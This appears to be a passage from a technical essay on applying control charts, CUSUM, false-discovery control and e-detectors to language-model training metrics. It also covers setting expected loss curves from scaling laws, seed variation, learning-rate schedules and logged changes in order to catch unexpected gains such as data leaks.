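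Criteria other than the worst case are also reasonable. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a gain of half a standard deviation with several procedures, all with an in-control ARL of 1,000. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but when the change came later, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure detected it sooner. Shiryaev–Roberts sums the evidence over all possible starting points, instead of keeping only the strongest as CUSUM does.

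The theory also implies that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. Bourazas tabulates $h = 2.85$ for an ARL of 100 and $h = 5.07$ for an ARL of 1,000, both with $k = 0.5$. For a one-sigma gain, Siegmund's formula gives delays of about 6.0 and 10.5 points, so a team can cut false alarms by 90% and wait only 4 or 5 points longer. With a Shewhart chart, the same reduction lengthens the delay from 11 points to 55.

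### Many metrics and many steps

A training run produces so many points that even an ARL of 741 leads to many false alarms. Fifty metrics measured at 200 checkpoints make 10,000 points, and three-sigma limits produce about 13.5 false alarms among them. A team that charts the training loss at each of 500,000 steps should expect about 675.

To average one false alarm in a run of 500,000 steps, a Shewhart chart needs a limit of about 4.6 standard deviations, which gives a 1 in 500,000 chance of a false alarm at each step. With this limit, the chart takes around 6,500 steps to detect a gain of one standard deviation. That is 1.3% of the run, so the delay might be acceptable for a metric recorded at every step. A CUSUM chart with the same false-alarm rate needs $h \approx 11.3$ and detects the gain in about 23 steps.

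Checkpoint metrics are harder to monitor because there are so few checkpoints. Allowing one false alarm across the 50 metrics requires a Shewhart limit of 3.7 sigma. Detecting a one-sigma gain then takes about 300 checkpoints on average, which is longer than the run. CUSUM charts with an ARL of 10,000 each ($h \approx 7.4$) detect the same gain in about 15.

### False-discovery control

A team can limit the share of its alarms that are false, rather than the number of false alarms. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, first calculates a p-value for each metric, which is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the observed one by chance. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th p-value is at most $rq/K$, where $q$ is the false discovery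 rate the team will tolerate. It then flags the $r$ metrics with the smallest p-values.

In an example with 50 metrics at one checkpoint and $q = 10\%$, the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0052, 0.0075 and 0.03, and the rest are much larger. Their limits are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.010. The fourth p-value is below its limit and the fifth isn't, so the procedure flags four metrics. A stricter method that requires every p-value to be below 0.002 would flag only two. The fourth metric has a residual of just 2.4, but the strong results on other metrics make it reasonable to include.

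If the metrics are independent, the false discovery rate at this checkpoint is at most 10%. This is an average over many repetitions, so a particular set of flags can still be entirely false. The guarantee also covers only one checkpoint chosen in advance. If nothing ever changes, the procedure has a 10% chance of flagging something at each checkpoint, so it will do so about 20 times over 200 checkpoints, which is more than the 13.5 false alarms from three-sigma limits.

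*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) extends the idea to data that arrive over time, using a running test statistic for each data stream instead of a p-value. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out a more basic problem with continuous charting. Any chart with a finite in-control ARL eventually signals even if nothing changes, and if the team reports its findings then, all of them are false. The worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%, whether the first false alarm takes 100 points or 10,000 on average.

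Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a ratio called "error over patience", which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A team that will monitor for at most 200 checkpoints and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% needs a ratio of 0.0005 or less. The 10% limit then holds whenever the team stops and reports within those 200 checkpoints, even if it decides when to stop after seeing the data.

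### E-detectors

Their method uses e-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed in *E-detectors* for data whose distribution is partly unknown. An e-detector is a running total $M(t)$ that is never negative. If nothing has changed, the average value of $M(t)$ when monitoring stops is at most the average number of points observed, whatever the stopping rule.

Gambling is a good way to understand this. Someone stakes a new dollar at every point on results being better than expected, and leaves all the winnings on the table. One version of the total is

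$$M(t) = L(t)\,\big(M(t-1) + 1\big),$$

where $L(t)$ is the factor by which the latest result multiplies the money. If no special cause is at work, the average factor is at most 1, so the total can't on average exceed the number of dollars staked. A chart that signals when the total reaches \$1,000 must therefore have an in-control ARL of at least 1,000.

For normally distributed residuals and a one-sigma gain, $L(t) = e^{g(t) - 0.5}$. When the distribution is unknown, a team can use $L = 1 + (x - 0.5)$ for a batch-average reward $x$ between 0 and 1. The guarantee then holds without normality or independence, as long as the expected reward, given all earlier results, stays at or below 0.5 while only common causes are at work. It fails if a good batch ordinarily raises the next batch's expected reward above 0.5.

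Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers' margins of victory and defeat in basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points and that the average before any improvement was −1 or worse. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the chart signalled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team, so the special cause of the gain was easy to find.

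This guarantee makes detection slower. If the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and stays there, the factor above makes the total grow by about 10% per batch, so it takes around 48 batches to reach 1,000. If the team knows that the rewards are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gain is two standard deviations, and the earlier CUSUM chart detects it in 4 batches. Doubling the stake, so that $L = 1 + 2(x - 0.5)$, shortens the 48 batches to 29, but a single batch with no reward would then reduce the total to zero. Since the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, the team can combine small and large stakes.

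To monitor $K$ metrics, Dandapanthula and Ramdas compute an e-detector for each one and sort the totals from largest to smallest. They find the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th total is at least $K/(\alpha r)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error over patience, and flag the top $r$ metrics. With 50 metrics and $\alpha = 0.0005$, a metric that rises alone is flagged when its total reaches 100,000, which takes roughly 23 checkpoints for a one-sigma gain with normal residuals. If ten metrics rise together, each total has to reach only 10,000, which takes about 19 checkpoints. The metrics may depend on one another, as long as each bet remains fair given the results of all the others.

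A team can get a stronger guarantee by splitting a single dollar among all possible starting points instead of staking a new dollar at each one. This limits the false discovery rate whenever the team stops, with no allowance for monitoring time. Late gains then take longer to detect because they begin with a smaller stake. With one of the weightings that Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe, a one-sigma gain that begins at checkpoint 150 could take about 20 checkpoints longer to detect.

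These methods identify which metrics changed. If the team only wants to know that something changed, it can combine the evidence from all the metrics and often detect the change sooner. Halme and Koivunen compared six such procedures on 100 simulated data streams, and different procedures were fastest when one stream changed than when all of them did. For training runs, this suggests using separate charts for different causes, since a leaked benchmark may raise only one score, while a leak of later tokens lowers the loss on almost all text.

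### Base rates

Most of a chart's alarms are false if special causes are rare enough. For example, if 1 check in 1,000 has a special cause, a chart that detects 80% of these and has a false-alarm rate of 0.135% will produce alarms of which only 37% are real.

Working with odds makes it easier to see what would help. Before the alarm, the odds of a real cause are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, $0.8/0.00135 \approx 593$, which gives odds of about 0.59 to 1, or a probability of 37%. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 standard deviations reduces the detection rate from 80% to 44%, but it makes false alarms more than 40 times rarer, so 93% of alarms have a real cause.

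After an alarm at three sigma, the team could test the checkpoint on fresh questions, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the errors in the two tests are independent, a second positive result multiplies the odds of a real cause by 16, to about 9.5 to 1, or a 90% probability, and the two tests together catch 64% of the real causes instead of 44%. The errors would not be independent if the team only rescored the same answers.

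The base rate is hard to know. Hochenbaum and colleagues report that anomalies at Twitter typically made up less than 1% of the points in application metrics, such as tweets per second. At a base rate of 1%, 86% of the alarms in the example above would be real. But a training run is a very different process, and the Twitter figure includes bad surprises as well as good ones. A team would do better to estimate its own rate by logging the outcome of each investigation.

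### Setting a limit from costs

Combined with a base rate, the earlier rule that spending $C$ to avoid a loss $L$ pays when $p > C/L$ gives a control limit. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a cause worth acting on at a given check, and suppose it raises the residual by $\delta$ standard deviations. After a residual of $g$, the odds of a cause are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, e^{\delta g - \delta^2/2}.$$

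The exponential is the ratio of two normal densities, one centred on $\delta$ and the other on zero. Setting these odds greater than $C/(L-C)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$g > \frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{L-C}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right).$$

The table applies this to a four-sigma gain whose cause would waste \$5 million, with the same invented response costs as before.

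| Response | Cost | Limit if 1 check in 1,000 has a cause | Limit if 1 in 100,000 has a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | \$5,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Hold the next step | \$50,000 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Halt the run | \$250,000 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The first base rate is probably far too high for a run with 10,000 points, since it implies ten \$5 million errors. At 1 in 100,000, such an error occurs about once in ten runs. The usual three-sigma limit is roughly right at that rate for starting an investigation, but much too low for halting the run.

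This formula treats each check as the only chance to catch the error. If the gain lasts, the team can still catch it at the next point, so a miss costs only the extra delay. Let $D$ be the cost of each point of delay, $\pi$ the probability that a harmful lasting gain begins at a given point, and $A$ the in-control ARL. The average cost per point is then approximately

$$\frac{C}{A} + \pi D \cdot \text{delay}.$$

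For a well-tuned CUSUM chart, the delay grows roughly as $(2/\delta^2)\ln A$. Differentiating with respect to $A$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$A = \frac{C\,\delta^2}{2\pi D}.$$

In a \$5 million run with 200 checkpoints, each wasted checkpoint costs \$25,000. If a one-sigma error begins once in ten runs, $\pi$ is 1/2,000. With investigations at \$5,000 each, the best ARL is 200, which requires $h = 3.5$ and gives a delay of about 7 checkpoints. If every alarm halted the run at a cost of \$250,000, the best ARL would be 10,000. Each chart would also need an ARL of 10,000 if investigations cost \$5,000 but the team had 50 charts and the error was equally likely to appear on any one of them, because $\pi$ would be 50 times smaller for each chart. Together the charts would produce about one false alarm per run.

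The documentation for SAS's statistics software lists economic design as one of three ways to choose $h$ and $k$, alongside target run lengths and error probabilities. Economic design needs more inputs than the other two, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. If the team's estimate of $\pi$ is wrong by a factor of two, $h$ changes by only about 0.7 in this example, which shifts the delay by 1 or 2 checkpoints.

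In RL, the harm from delay may grow because training reinforces an exploit once the model has found it. Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM procedure for harm that multiplies by a factor $\beta$ with each point of delay. It adds $\ln \beta$ at every update, so for harm that grows by 10% per point and a one-sigma gain, the chart subtracts about 0.40 each time instead of 0.5. The team then has to raise $h$ to keep the same in-control ARL.

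### Alarm fatigue

All these calculations assume that staff investigate the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. But people tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms, which is called alarm fatigue. Over a 60-day run, 13.5 false alarms is about one every four or five days, which a team could probably handle. Charting every step produces 675, or more than 11 a day, and a team is very unlikely to keep taking them seriously for two months.

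Schulze, Huebser and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Statistical Process Control via 1D-ResNet Pretraining*, measured how many false alarms a conventional chart produces on synthetic factory data. The chart signalled when a value crossed a control limit, or when more than seven values in a row rose, fell or stayed on the same side of the mean. It caught every violation of the product's tolerance limits, but 42.9% of its alarms were false. A neural network the researchers trained for the task reduced this to 14.4% but missed 25.7% of the deteriorations it should have detected.

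The 42.9% may overstate the problem. Schulze and colleagues counted an alarm as false if the value was still within tolerance, but a control chart is supposed to warn of a change before it produces defective parts. They counted false alarms but did not measure how people responded to them, so the study is indirect evidence about fatigue. They argue that stopping production for so many false alarms makes conventional charts uneconomic.

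Extra rules are a common source of false alarms. Eight residuals in a row fall above the expected curve by chance about once every 510 points on average. Adding this rule to a one-sided three-sigma chart shortens the in-control ARL from 741 to around 300. A CUSUM chart also detects such runs, and its in-control ARL is longer than that of the three-sigma chart alone.

If a team can't investigate every alarm, it should raise the limit instead of skipping alarms at random. Suppose that with a three-sigma limit, a chart detects 80% of real causes and produces 13.5 false alarms per run. If staff investigate a random half of the alarms, they find 40% of the causes and investigate about 7 false alarms. Raising the limit to four sigma would catch 44% of the causes with 0.3 false alarms per run.

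Ranking the alarms is better still, because the team can then spend its limited time on the most important ones. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend this for anyone who monitors many variables. They also advise against signalling changes that are too small to matter, even if a chart can detect them reliably. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.004, a team that doesn't care about gains below 0.008 nats could raise $k$ from 0.5 to 1.5, which tunes the chart to gains of 0.012. With $h$ still at 5, false alarms would almost disappear, but a gain of 0.012 would take about 4 points to detect instead of 2 or 3. Lowering $h$ to about 1.7 would restore an in-control ARL of 1,000 and most of the lost speed.

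## Setting the expected curve when the process is meant to change

To use these charts, a training team has to produce the expected curve and the standard deviation itself, often from very few earlier runs.

A flat centre line fails because training lowers the loss by design. Suppose held-out loss falls steadily from 2.60 to 2.30 over 100 checkpoints, with a scatter of 0.004. If the first few checkpoints set the centre line, the chart flags nearly every later one as a gain. If all 100 checkpoints set it, the planned fall alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.087. The limits are then 0.26 above and below the mean, and the chart would miss a leak that lowered the loss by 0.05 halfway through.

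The scatter changes during training too. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that estimates of held-out loss get more precise as models get larger and train on more tokens. Training loss at a single step is an average over one batch of text, so tripling the batch size divides its standard deviation by about 1.7. Three-sigma limits set before the change would then be 5.2 of the new standard deviations from the centre.

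Successive residuals also tend to be similar, which is called autocorrelation. A slightly wrong expected curve or a stretch of unusually easy text puts many residuals in a row on the same side of zero. Smoothing increases autocorrelation. If a team plots the average loss over the last 100 steps, neighbouring points share 99 of their 100 values, so their autocorrelation is 0.99 even if the individual losses are independent.

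The largest runs have few or no precedents. A factory can collect data from hundreds of batches before it sets limits, but a company may train only one model of its largest size before it moves on to a new design.

### From loss to a chartable residual

The usual remedy is to chart only the part of the loss that the team couldn't predict:

1. Before the run, write down the expected loss at each checkpoint.
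2. Compute the favourable residual, using the standard deviation for that stage of the run.
3. If successive residuals are correlated, predict each one from the one before and keep only the difference.
4. Chart the differences.
5. After a planned change, such as a new data mixture, switch to a new expected curve.

Zwetsloot and colleagues advise splitting the past data for this kind of chart, using one part to fit the model and the other to set the limits. Without the split, the limits are too narrow, because a fitted curve bends towards the data it was fitted to. Suppose a team fits a curve with five constants to ten earlier runs. The scatter of those runs around the curve is only about 0.71 times the true standard deviation, while the scatter of new runs of similar size around it is about 1.22 times the true value. Three-sigma limits based on the first figure would produce false signals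 of a gain about 4% of the time, instead of 0.135%.

### Scaling laws from smaller runs

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of a run. The most common form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

$L$ is the loss at the end of the run, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term $A/N^a$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^b$ is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents $a$ and $b$ determine how quickly these terms shrink. A team estimates $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ by fitting the formula to small runs.

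With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 ($E = 1.69$, $A = 406$, $B = 411$, $a = 0.34$, $b = 0.28$), a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of $1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94$. Doubling the data would lower this by only about 0.03, so small errors in the prediction matter.

OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's final loss used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Teams now also publish such forecasts before the run. Marin, an open project that releases its training code, data and records, did so for a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes a smaller model in the same series. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a 0.2%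 error is about 0.004 nats, roughly the effect of training on 9% more text.

A single accurate forecast doesn't give a standard deviation, but other studies have tested several runs. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to models for particle physics and uses it to predict five later runs with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The errors averaged 0.26%, and the largest was 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) extends the idea to language models with new mixtures of data and sizes up to 7 billion parameters. Its errors averaged 0.15%, and the largest was 0.96%. If errors with that average were normally distributed, the largest would be about five standard deviations from zero, so large errors are probably more common than a normal distribution implies. Three-sigma limits around such a curve would therefore produce false alarms at more than the textbook rate.

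Marin has also had a result better than its forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, and the run beat it, according to the site that reposted the announcement. Whether this was an unexpected gain depends on the margin. If typical forecast errors are 0.2%, a final loss of 2.247 would be unremarkable, while 2.20 would need an explanation.

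Forecasts get less reliable the further they extend beyond the pilot runs, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates with synthetic data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates how an error in one pilot run affects the forecast. If $E$ is known, the fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the excess loss, $L - E$, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the pilot results. Suppose each of five pilots uses ten times the compute of the one before, and the full run uses 100 times the compute of the largest. The weights, from the smallest pilot to the largest, are then −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

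With these weights, errors in the pilots can hide false gains in the full run. If contaminated data makes the largest pilot's excess loss 5% too low, the forecast is also about 5% too low, and the same contamination in the full run would produce no favourable residual. A badly tuned smallest pilot has a similar effect, because an excess loss 5% too high there lowers the forecast by 3%. Before trusting the curve, a team should check the surprisingly good pilots at least as carefully as the full run.

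The spread between alternative fits is also a poor measure of the forecast's uncertainty. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) trained one model per combination of size and data, always with the same seed, then repeated the curve fitting from 30 different seeds. The spread across those fits shows how stable the fitting procedure is, but not how much the loss would change if the models were retrained.

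### Earlier runs of the same recipe

Repeating a run with different seeds measures that variation directly. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, the final held-out loss of a 50-million-parameter model has a standard deviation of 0.0027 between seeds, almost none of which comes from the limited amount of held-out text. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a similar figure for a 5.5-million-parameter model. Over five seeds, the model's perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, averaged 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, equivalent to about 0.003 nats of loss. Those runs all used the same data order, so the figure excludes the variation that comes from changing it.

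Both models are tiny, and it is unclear how far the numbers apply to large ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that repeating training with different seeds takes too much compute at large scale, and proposes measuring the scatter among the last checkpoints of a single run instead. This takes little compute, but it misses any difference that affects the whole run.

The most systematic evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Results were largely consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in loss and ended with much worse benchmark scores than the rest. Statistics computed from the parameters of these two runs looked unusual long before the scores did.

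Including runs with spikes in the baseline would make a chart much worse at detecting gains. Suppose eight runs end at almost the same loss and two runs with spikes end 0.05 higher. The standard deviation of all ten is about 0.021, and the mean is 0.01 above the eight normal runs. The favourable limit, three standard deviations below the mean, is then more than 0.05 below the normal runs, so even a gain of 0.05 wouldn't cross it. The team can justify leaving the two runs out because the spikes are an identifiable special cause.

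A small baseline can also hide outliers. If a team computes the standard deviation from ten runs, none of those ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from their mean, because an extreme run also increases the standard deviation. A three-sigma limit therefore can't flag any of them. The team can use a lower limit, as van der Wal and colleagues did when they looked for outliers beyond two standard deviations, or compare each run with the other nine.

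In some settings there isn't one typical outcome. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs, trained on data with added noise, that differ only in their seeds. Two of them diverged, meaning that their loss rose and stayed high. None of 20 seeds diverged on the clean data. When only some of a recipe's runs diverge, an average of all the runs describes neither group.

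The spread between runs also differs from the scatter within a run, and a team needs both to set up a chart. Suppose the loss within a run has a standard deviation of 0.001 around that run's own smooth curve, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.0027. A run whose seed makes it one standard deviation better than average, which is common, will be 2.7 within-run standard deviations better than expected at every checkpoint. The CUSUM chart from the previous section would signal after about three points. So a team should judge the run's overall level against the spread between runs, and sudden changes in level against the scatter within a run.

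### A smaller run as the reference

Repeating a full-size run may be too expensive, but a smaller run can provide the shape of the expected curve. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes loss curves from models of different sizes that nearly coincide after rescaling. The remaining differences come mostly from random seeds.

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They divided each loss curve by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves coincide if the models have the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule and the same optimiser timescale, which is the fraction of the run over which the optimiser effectively averages its updates.

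This reference helped the team find a fault in a run with 1.8 billion parameters. A rise in the training loss was visible only after 90% of training, and only when the curve was smoothed. The run's residuals from the curve of a 500-million-parameter run showed that the trouble began at about 60%, when the job had restarted on a different allocation of hardware. The cause was a numerical error in the program that computed the loss, which occurred only when the hardware processed the data in portions of certain sizes. Without knowing when the trouble began, the team might have spent its time looking for repeated data near the end of the run.

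Bergsma and colleagues also found an unexpected gain in the series with the most data per parameter. The larger models' training loss fell below the reference late in training, while held-out loss stayed on its projected course. That pattern fits memorised or repeated text, though they don't establish the cause. A chart of training loss would have flagged the gain, and checking held-out loss would have immediately shown that it wasn't a general improvement.

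The final loss isn't known during a run, so the team needs another way to scale the curve. Bergsma and colleagues choose the value that best aligns the run with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. This works well for faults that begin later, but it can hide gains present from the start. If a leak lowers the loss by 10% throughout, the best alignment uses a final loss 10% lower, and every residual is zero. To catch this, the team can compare the final loss implied by the alignment with the one its scaling law predicts.

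### The run's own recent past

A team with neither pilots nor repeats can still predict the next loss from the last few. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* similarly fits a curve to the first part of a run's held-out losses and extrapolates it to the end. A simpler method keeps a running average that updates at every point.

A running-average baseline hides a lasting gain by gradually absorbing it. Suppose the baseline gives 10% of its weight to each new measurement, and the loss drops suddenly and stays down. After $n$ points, the baseline has absorbed $1 - 0.9^n$ of the gain, which is more than half by the seventh point. For a gain of one standard deviation, the expected residual is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. A CUSUM chart with $k = 0.5$ adds the excess over 0.5 each time. These additions total about 1.7 before the residuals drop below 0.5, far short of the limit of 5. The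 chart would detect this gain in about ten points if the baseline were fixed, but with the running average it will probably never detect it, except by a false alarm.

The chart is even worse at detecting slow gains. If the loss improves by an extra 0.05 standard deviations at every point, the residual settles at 0.5. After 100 points the total gain is 5 standard deviations, but the chart has only added up residuals of 0.5 or less.

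The same lag causes false alarms, because the loss is supposed to fall. If the loss normally falls by 0.001 per checkpoint, a running average with weight 0.1 stays 0.01 above it. With a scatter of 0.004, ordinary checkpoints then look better than expected by an average of 2.5 times the scatter. The baseline therefore has to include the slope as well as the level.

Short rolling windows are better suited to sudden spikes. In its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin compared the size of each parameter update with the average over 128 steps, and skipped the update if it was more than two standard deviations above that average. This check acts immediately, so it doesn't matter that the average would move halfway to a new level within 64 steps of a lasting change.

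To detect gains that last, the team should keep the curve fixed while it monitors, and refit it only after checking that the recent points are sound. Zwetsloot and colleagues discuss self-starting charts, which begin after a few measurements and update after every point that doesn't signal. These charts depend heavily on their early estimates. A gain too small to signal also goes into the baseline and makes the next gain harder to detect.

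### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate usually starts high and decreases later in the run, which lowers the loss, sometimes abruptly. A scaling law fitted to finished runs doesn't describe this drop. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains that partway through a run, the learning rate hasn't yet fallen as far as it had in the runs used to fit the law. The loss is therefore higher than predicted for most of the run, which could conceal a false gain, and falls to the predicted level at the end.

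Their multi-power law predicts the loss at every step $t$ after the initial warm-up:

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,\big(S_1(t) + S_W\big)^{-\alpha} - R(t).$$

Here $S_1(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps up to $t$, and $S_W$ is the sum during warm-up. The first two terms describe a run at a constant rate, with progress measured by total learning rate instead of by the number of steps. $R(t)$ is the further reduction from lowering the rate:

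$$R(t) = B\sum_{k=1}^{t} (\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k)\Big[1 - \big(C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma} S_k(t) + 1\big)^{-\beta}\Big].$$

$\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, and $S_k(t)$ is the sum of the rates from step $k$ to step $t$. Each cut in the learning rate has a benefit proportional to its size. The benefit arrives gradually because the square bracket starts near zero and approaches 1 as training continues. The team fits the remaining constants ($L_0$, $A$, $B$, $C$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$) to two or three runs.

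In one experiment, the learning rate dropped from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps. The loss eventually fell about 0.09 below that of a run that kept the higher rate, when the two were compared at equal learning rate summed over steps. With a residual standard deviation of 0.004, that is a gain of more than 20 standard deviations. Any chart whose expected curve assumes a constant learning rate would signal, even though there was no special cause.

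Luo and colleagues fitted the law to runs of at most 24,000 steps and used it to predict runs on unseen schedules, including some of 72,000 steps. For models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.004 to 0.005, about a twentieth of the drop in the example.

A cut keeps lowering the loss long after the initial steep drop. In experiments with a single cut, $\beta = 0.4$ worked well. With this value, the loss takes 68 times as long to reach 90% of its eventual reduction as to reach half of it. If a team restarts the chart after the steep part and assumes the old slope, the rest of the reduction will look like a slow unexplained gain.

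The law has no term for model size, so a team can't rely on its constants for a much larger model. Luo and colleagues also assume fresh data at every step, so the law doesn't account for gains from repeated text. This is useful for a chart, because any such gain stays in the residuals.

The same learning-rate cut can also lower the loss on one held-out dataset and raise it on another. When Marin lengthened the periods of decreasing learning rate in its 8-billion-parameter run, the loss fell on text resembling the training data but rose on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The team traced the rise to a space at the end of those texts. The training texts had no such space, and the longer decay made the model more confident that a text shouldn't end with one. Each held-out dataset therefore needs its own expected curve.

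### Removing autocorrelation

When a chart plots single measurements, engineers often estimate the standard deviation from the differences between successive points. This works for independent data but fails badly for autocorrelated data.

Let $\sigma$ be the true standard deviation of the residuals and $\rho$ the correlation between neighbours. The difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. For independent points this is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so the standard method in effect divides by $\sqrt{2}$ to recover $\sigma$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the same division gives $\sigma\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32\sigma$. Limits at three times this estimate are about $0.95\sigma$ from the centre, and about 17% of ordinary points cross the favourable limit, instead of the intended 0.135%. The false alarms also come in long clusters, which makes them look like real signals.

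The team could instead estimate $\sigma$ from the full scatter of residuals in earlier runs. Each point would then have the right chance of crossing a three-sigma limit. A CUSUM chart would still give far too many false alarms, because it would add up the points in each random excursion as if they were independent.

Predicting each residual from the last one solves this. If $g(t)$ is the favourable residual, measured in units of $\sigma$, the team charts

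$$e(t) = \frac{g(t) - \rho\,g(t-1)}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

If the correlation between two points shrinks by the same factor for each step between them, these values are independent with a standard deviation of 1, so the ordinary control limits apply.

But this changes which gains are easy to detect. If $\rho = 0.9$, a sudden lasting gain of $2\sigma$ raises the first charted value by $2/0.436 \approx 4.6$ on average, so a three-sigma limit catches it immediately about 94% of the time. Every later value rises by only $0.2/0.436 \approx 0.46$, because the previous residual already predicts most of the gain. For a gain of $1\sigma$, the chart has a 24% chance of catching it at the first point. After that, even a CUSUM chart tuned to the remaining rise of 0.23 takes about 90 points to signal, compared with 10 for the same gain in independent data.

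No chart can avoid this loss entirely, because correlated points carry less information. With $\rho = 0.9$, it takes about 19 points to estimate a long-run average as well as one independent point. Plotting only every twentieth point would reduce the correlation to 0.12, but it would leave only ten points from a run with 200 checkpoints. The team would do better to remove avoidable correlation first, by charting unsmoothed losses and correcting an expected curve that is visibly the wrong shape.

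### Planned changes and who may declare them

Teams often change a run's settings partway through. Arcee AI's *trinity large*, for example, describes how the company raised the batch size after 5 trillion tokens. Marin increased the batch size of its 8-billion-parameter run from 4 million tokens to 12 million and later 16 million, changed the data mixture several times, and raised and lowered the learning rate. The team divided the run into five phases afterwards and writes that these "were not planned in advance".

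A team that knows about a change can prepare the chart for it. If the batch size increases, the team can narrow the limits on training loss, and adjust the expected curve if the learning rate also changes. A longer context lowers the average loss because the model predicts more tokens with a lot of earlier text available, so held-out loss should still be measured at the original context length. A new data mixture shifts training loss because its text is easier or harder to predict. Held-out loss on fixed text is a better measure, but it still depends on how closely the new data resembles that text. After Marin switched to a different web dataset, the loss on one standard held-out set was considerably lower. Marin's team suspected that the new dataset and the held-out set had similar formatting, and didn't investigate further.

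A planned change should have a predicted size as well as a date. Without a prediction, anyone who resets the chart at the change will treat whatever happens next as normal, including errors that came with the change. The new data for the last phase of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run accidentally included test questions from GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. This left the model's standard GSM8k score about 22 points below that of the weakest comparable model, because the leaked questions had a different format from the test. If the formats had matched, the score might well have risen, and the team could easily have attributed the rise to better data.

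A team can use short trial runs to predict the size of the change. Marin branched off from a mostly trained model, mixed in a candidate dataset at around 30%, and lowered the learning rate quickly to see the effect. Data that people considered high-quality reliably lowered the loss on similar held-out text, but on its own it didn't improve benchmark results. A team that knew this would expect an improvement on the loss chart but not on the benchmark chart.

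Changes also cause temporary shifts in the loss. When Marin altered the design of its 32-billion-parameter model at step 80,000, the loss jumped and then took about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, to recover. A chart restarted at the top of the jump would have shown that recovery as a large gain.

A signal is harder to handle when someone explains it afterwards by pointing to a change. The explanation may be correct, and rejecting it would leave the chart signalling for the rest of the run. But engineers make so many changes during a long run that a recent one is often available to blame. Suppose a team makes 40 small changes at random times over 200 checkpoints. The chance that at least one falls within the five checkpoints before any given signal is about 64%, even if none of the changes has any effect.

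Another episode from the same Marin run shows the value of a reliable log. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while held-out losses were unaffected. The team normally saw this pattern after changing the data mixture, but it hadn't changed the mixture. That suggested a problem with the shuffling, which used a formula that took little compute but could place related documents close together. Without a reliable log, someone could have assumed that the mixture had changed, and the team might have missed the fault. The shift disappeared when the team repeated this phase with a better shuffle, but the repeat also used different mathematics data, so it didn't isolate the effect of the shuffle.

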